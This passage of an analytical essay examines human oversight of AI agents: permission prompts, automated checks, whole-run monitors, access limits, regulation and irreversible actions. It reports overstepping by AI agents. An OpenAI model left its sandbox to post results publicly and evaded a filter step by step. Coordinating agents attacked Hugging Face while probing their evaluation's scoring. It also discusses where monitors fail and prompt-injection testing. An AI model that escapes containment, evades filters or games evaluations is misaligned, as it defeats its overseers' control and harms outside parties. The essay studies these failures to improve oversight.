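The best data on how people supervise agents come from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software for a programmer, and in manual mode it asks for permission before it runs a command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often,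 in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of oversight. In 32% of interruptions, users said they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to do the next step themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

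In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checking the default for many Claude Code users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Users could have been right to approve 97% of the prompts if nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

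A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). The automated check blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The remaining two numbers in this table follow from Anthropic's figures on how often one caught what the other missed.

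| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, so the commands that the software missed were also harder for people to catch.

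The testers got worse with practice, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Outside the laboratory, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. If a rule required approval of every command, some users would therefore switch the prompts off.

The experiment is strong evidence against routine approval, but it has limits. The testers worked on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own at risk. The experiment covered only one kind of decision, and the results come from a company that sells the automated check. The results also don't show how many harmless commands the testers and the software would have stopped.

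Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated checks. However, an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that the automated check is better than constantly asking a person for approval. Willison (2026) points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios were tried ten times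 each against three Claude models with the check switched on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If scenarios are the right unit to count, rather than attempts, the result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of new scenarios.

### Watching the whole run

Checking each command can miss harm that builds up over many commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring.

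In one case, staff told the model to post its results only in an internal chat. The model also found instructions in the project's materials to submit results to a public website, left the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on the website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When an automatic filter blocked its first attempt, it got around the filter in a series of steps. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

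OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, because models had been losing them during long runs. It also built a monitor that watches the entire run for signs that the model is evading a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

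This arrangement still includes individual review, but the user reviews a whole run, and only when the monitor flags it. She has far fewer cases to review and sees the history that a permission prompt leaves out, but she depends on the monitor to flag the runs that need her review.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than the old safeguards, though OpenAI gave no catch rate. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

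### Limiting what an agent can reach

Unlike monitoring, restricting an agent's permissions can prevent a harmful action even if it goes unrecognised. If the benefits agent has no access to the payment system, it can draft a decision to stop a payment but cannot carry it out, whatever led to that decision. Willison prefers this approach and wants to run agents without the data or tools that could do harm if somebody misdirected them.

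Manheim and Homewood explain that preset limits are enough when engineers know a system and can define every state it may enter. A fuel injection pump, for example, works too fast for anyone to supervise but meets this condition. The order limits that brokers must build into automated trading follow the same approach. General-purpose agents don't fit it well, because nobody can list in advance everything they might do or every setting in which they will do it. Where the limits are incomplete, Manheim and Homewood think some continuing human involvement is necessary. They also cite an argument that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems.

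*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes the more moderate position that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom. Doing so is commercially difficult because an agent that can't reach the payment system leaves work for someone else. Anthropic says that business users who adopted automated checks submitted about 25% more code changes than they had before, or than other users did, and every restriction reduces that gain.

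### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

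A person would have needed more than 190 hours to look at each of those messages and files for ten seconds. Even a monitor that followed each agent's complete run might have missed the pattern, because the agents were acting together. Anthropic says it designed its own monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but it has not published evidence of how often this works.

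Detection was slow compared with the attack. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. In its account of the long-running model, published the same day, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. The attack doesn't contradict that statement, which concerned limited use by staff, but a company can report only the circumvention it has noticed.

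OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) also reports that OpenAI paused some training after the attack. These pauses show that a developer can stop work at considerable cost to itself, but not that it would do so before an outside company had been harmed, or that anyone else could have made it stop.

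### What outsiders can stop

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Articles 91 and 92 let it demand documents and evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can include the source code. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

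The Commission can keep a model off the European market, which is the strongest of the outside powers discussed here. This power is poorly suited to interrupting an agent's run, because the Commission must first gather evidence and deal with the provider. The Act's recitals also exempt a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A research agent inside a laboratory could be exempt until it harms somebody.

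Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a developer kept its records and followed its own procedures, but it is too infrequent to be relied on to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over in three days. At the August rate, Anthropic's agents would make about 12 billion decisions between audits. The auditor would have to rely on samples and on tests of the monitor, and someone would need the power to act on a bad result.

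Evaluators who work inside a laboratory would be there when something goes wrong. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in people from several outside organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. They should therefore see far more than an auditor who receives a prepared file. But an evaluator who sees a dangerous run could not end it without persuading Anthropic, which also decides whom to admit. Laux's proposals for auditors, such as fixed terms and several bodies that can check one another, would make these evaluators harder to influence.

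The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its auditors can see what a company agrees to show them, but they can't order the company to stop anything.

Companies have also begun to disclose more voluntarily. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI will regularly publish accounts of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and has released the first six. Such reports help other developers test for the same faults, but the company chooses which incidents to publish.

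None of these outsiders can act within seconds, so the power to interrupt an agent will stay with the developer or the deployer. But outsiders can find out whether the monitor works, and the Commission can keep a model off the market if its monitor does not work.

### Acts that nobody can undo

A pause or a rollback limits the damage only if someone can reverse what the agent has already done. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on the public website, but other participants in the competition had already seen the method. They used it in several record-breaking entries, including one from a rival company's model. Nobody was hurt, and the field may have gained. If the model had posted patients' records, withdrawing them would have been just as ineffective.

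Some actions can't be undone, which is a reason to keep requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes confidential material, destroys the only copy of something or sends money it can't recover. An attack by an autonomous weapon is the extreme example. The approval is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the agent can't act if the reviewer is absent or undecided. It also establishes in advance who is responsible for the action.

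Requiring human approval for decisions that are hard to undo needn't be expensive. If one decision in 10,000 is hard to undo, a company whose agents make a billion decisions a month would need 100,000 approvals. About 100 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each, whereas spending ten seconds on every decision would take 17,000 reviewers.

In Anthropic's experiment, even testers at the start of a session rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so making prompts rarer would not be enough. The reviewer would also have to know something that the monitor doesn't, for instance that a database labelled as a test copy is the live one. In Allegheny County, hotline workers noticed faulty scores partly because they had the family's records. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they look harder at larger decisions, although some may just have preferred another plan.

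A stricter arrangement requires the person to take the action herself. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave the automated mode or run the command herself. She can still make a mistake, but is less likely to make it by clicking through a prompt. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that automated checking would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

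Someone has to decide which acts belong on the list, and the hardest cases involve steps that are each reversible but can still cause lasting harm. If the benefits agency stops a payment and later restores it, the claimant may already have lost their flat. The agency could let the AI agent request documents and calculate entitlements without review, but require a caseworker to decide whether to stop a payment when doing so would leave someone unable to pay the next month's rent.

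### When monitoring is good enough

For everything else, the comparison is between a monitor and the review people would actually do. A fair trial would randomly assign similar work to manual approval or monitoring, and people who don't know which was used would grade the harm. That would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison of real sessions.

The company would also need to plant harmful actions in ordinary work, including sequences in which each step looks innocent by itself. If the monitor stopped 300 out of 300, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. Outsiders should write the test cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with synthetic cases, and the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and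 Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, which remains unknown.

People would have to read some of the transcripts they currently never see. If they read 1,000 at random from the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's second system flags each week and found nothing harmful, the share of harmful transcripts could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents had access to.

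Mistaken blocks matter less here than mistaken overrides do in a benefits office, because when the monitor blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. Even if half of the 21,000 blocks in August had been mistaken, each of the 30,000 places where an agent was running would have averaged about one unnecessary interruption every three months. A company can therefore set such a monitor to block on fairly weak suspicion.

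The company should separately test how quickly it can stop an agent. It should measure the time from the first harmful step until the agent has actually stopped, and compare this with how long the harm takes. It should also simulate several agents acting together, since the attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable source.

A good result would apply only to the models in the trial, because newer models may behave differently. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met the barrier around their working environment, but the new one kept trying for an hour and found a way out.
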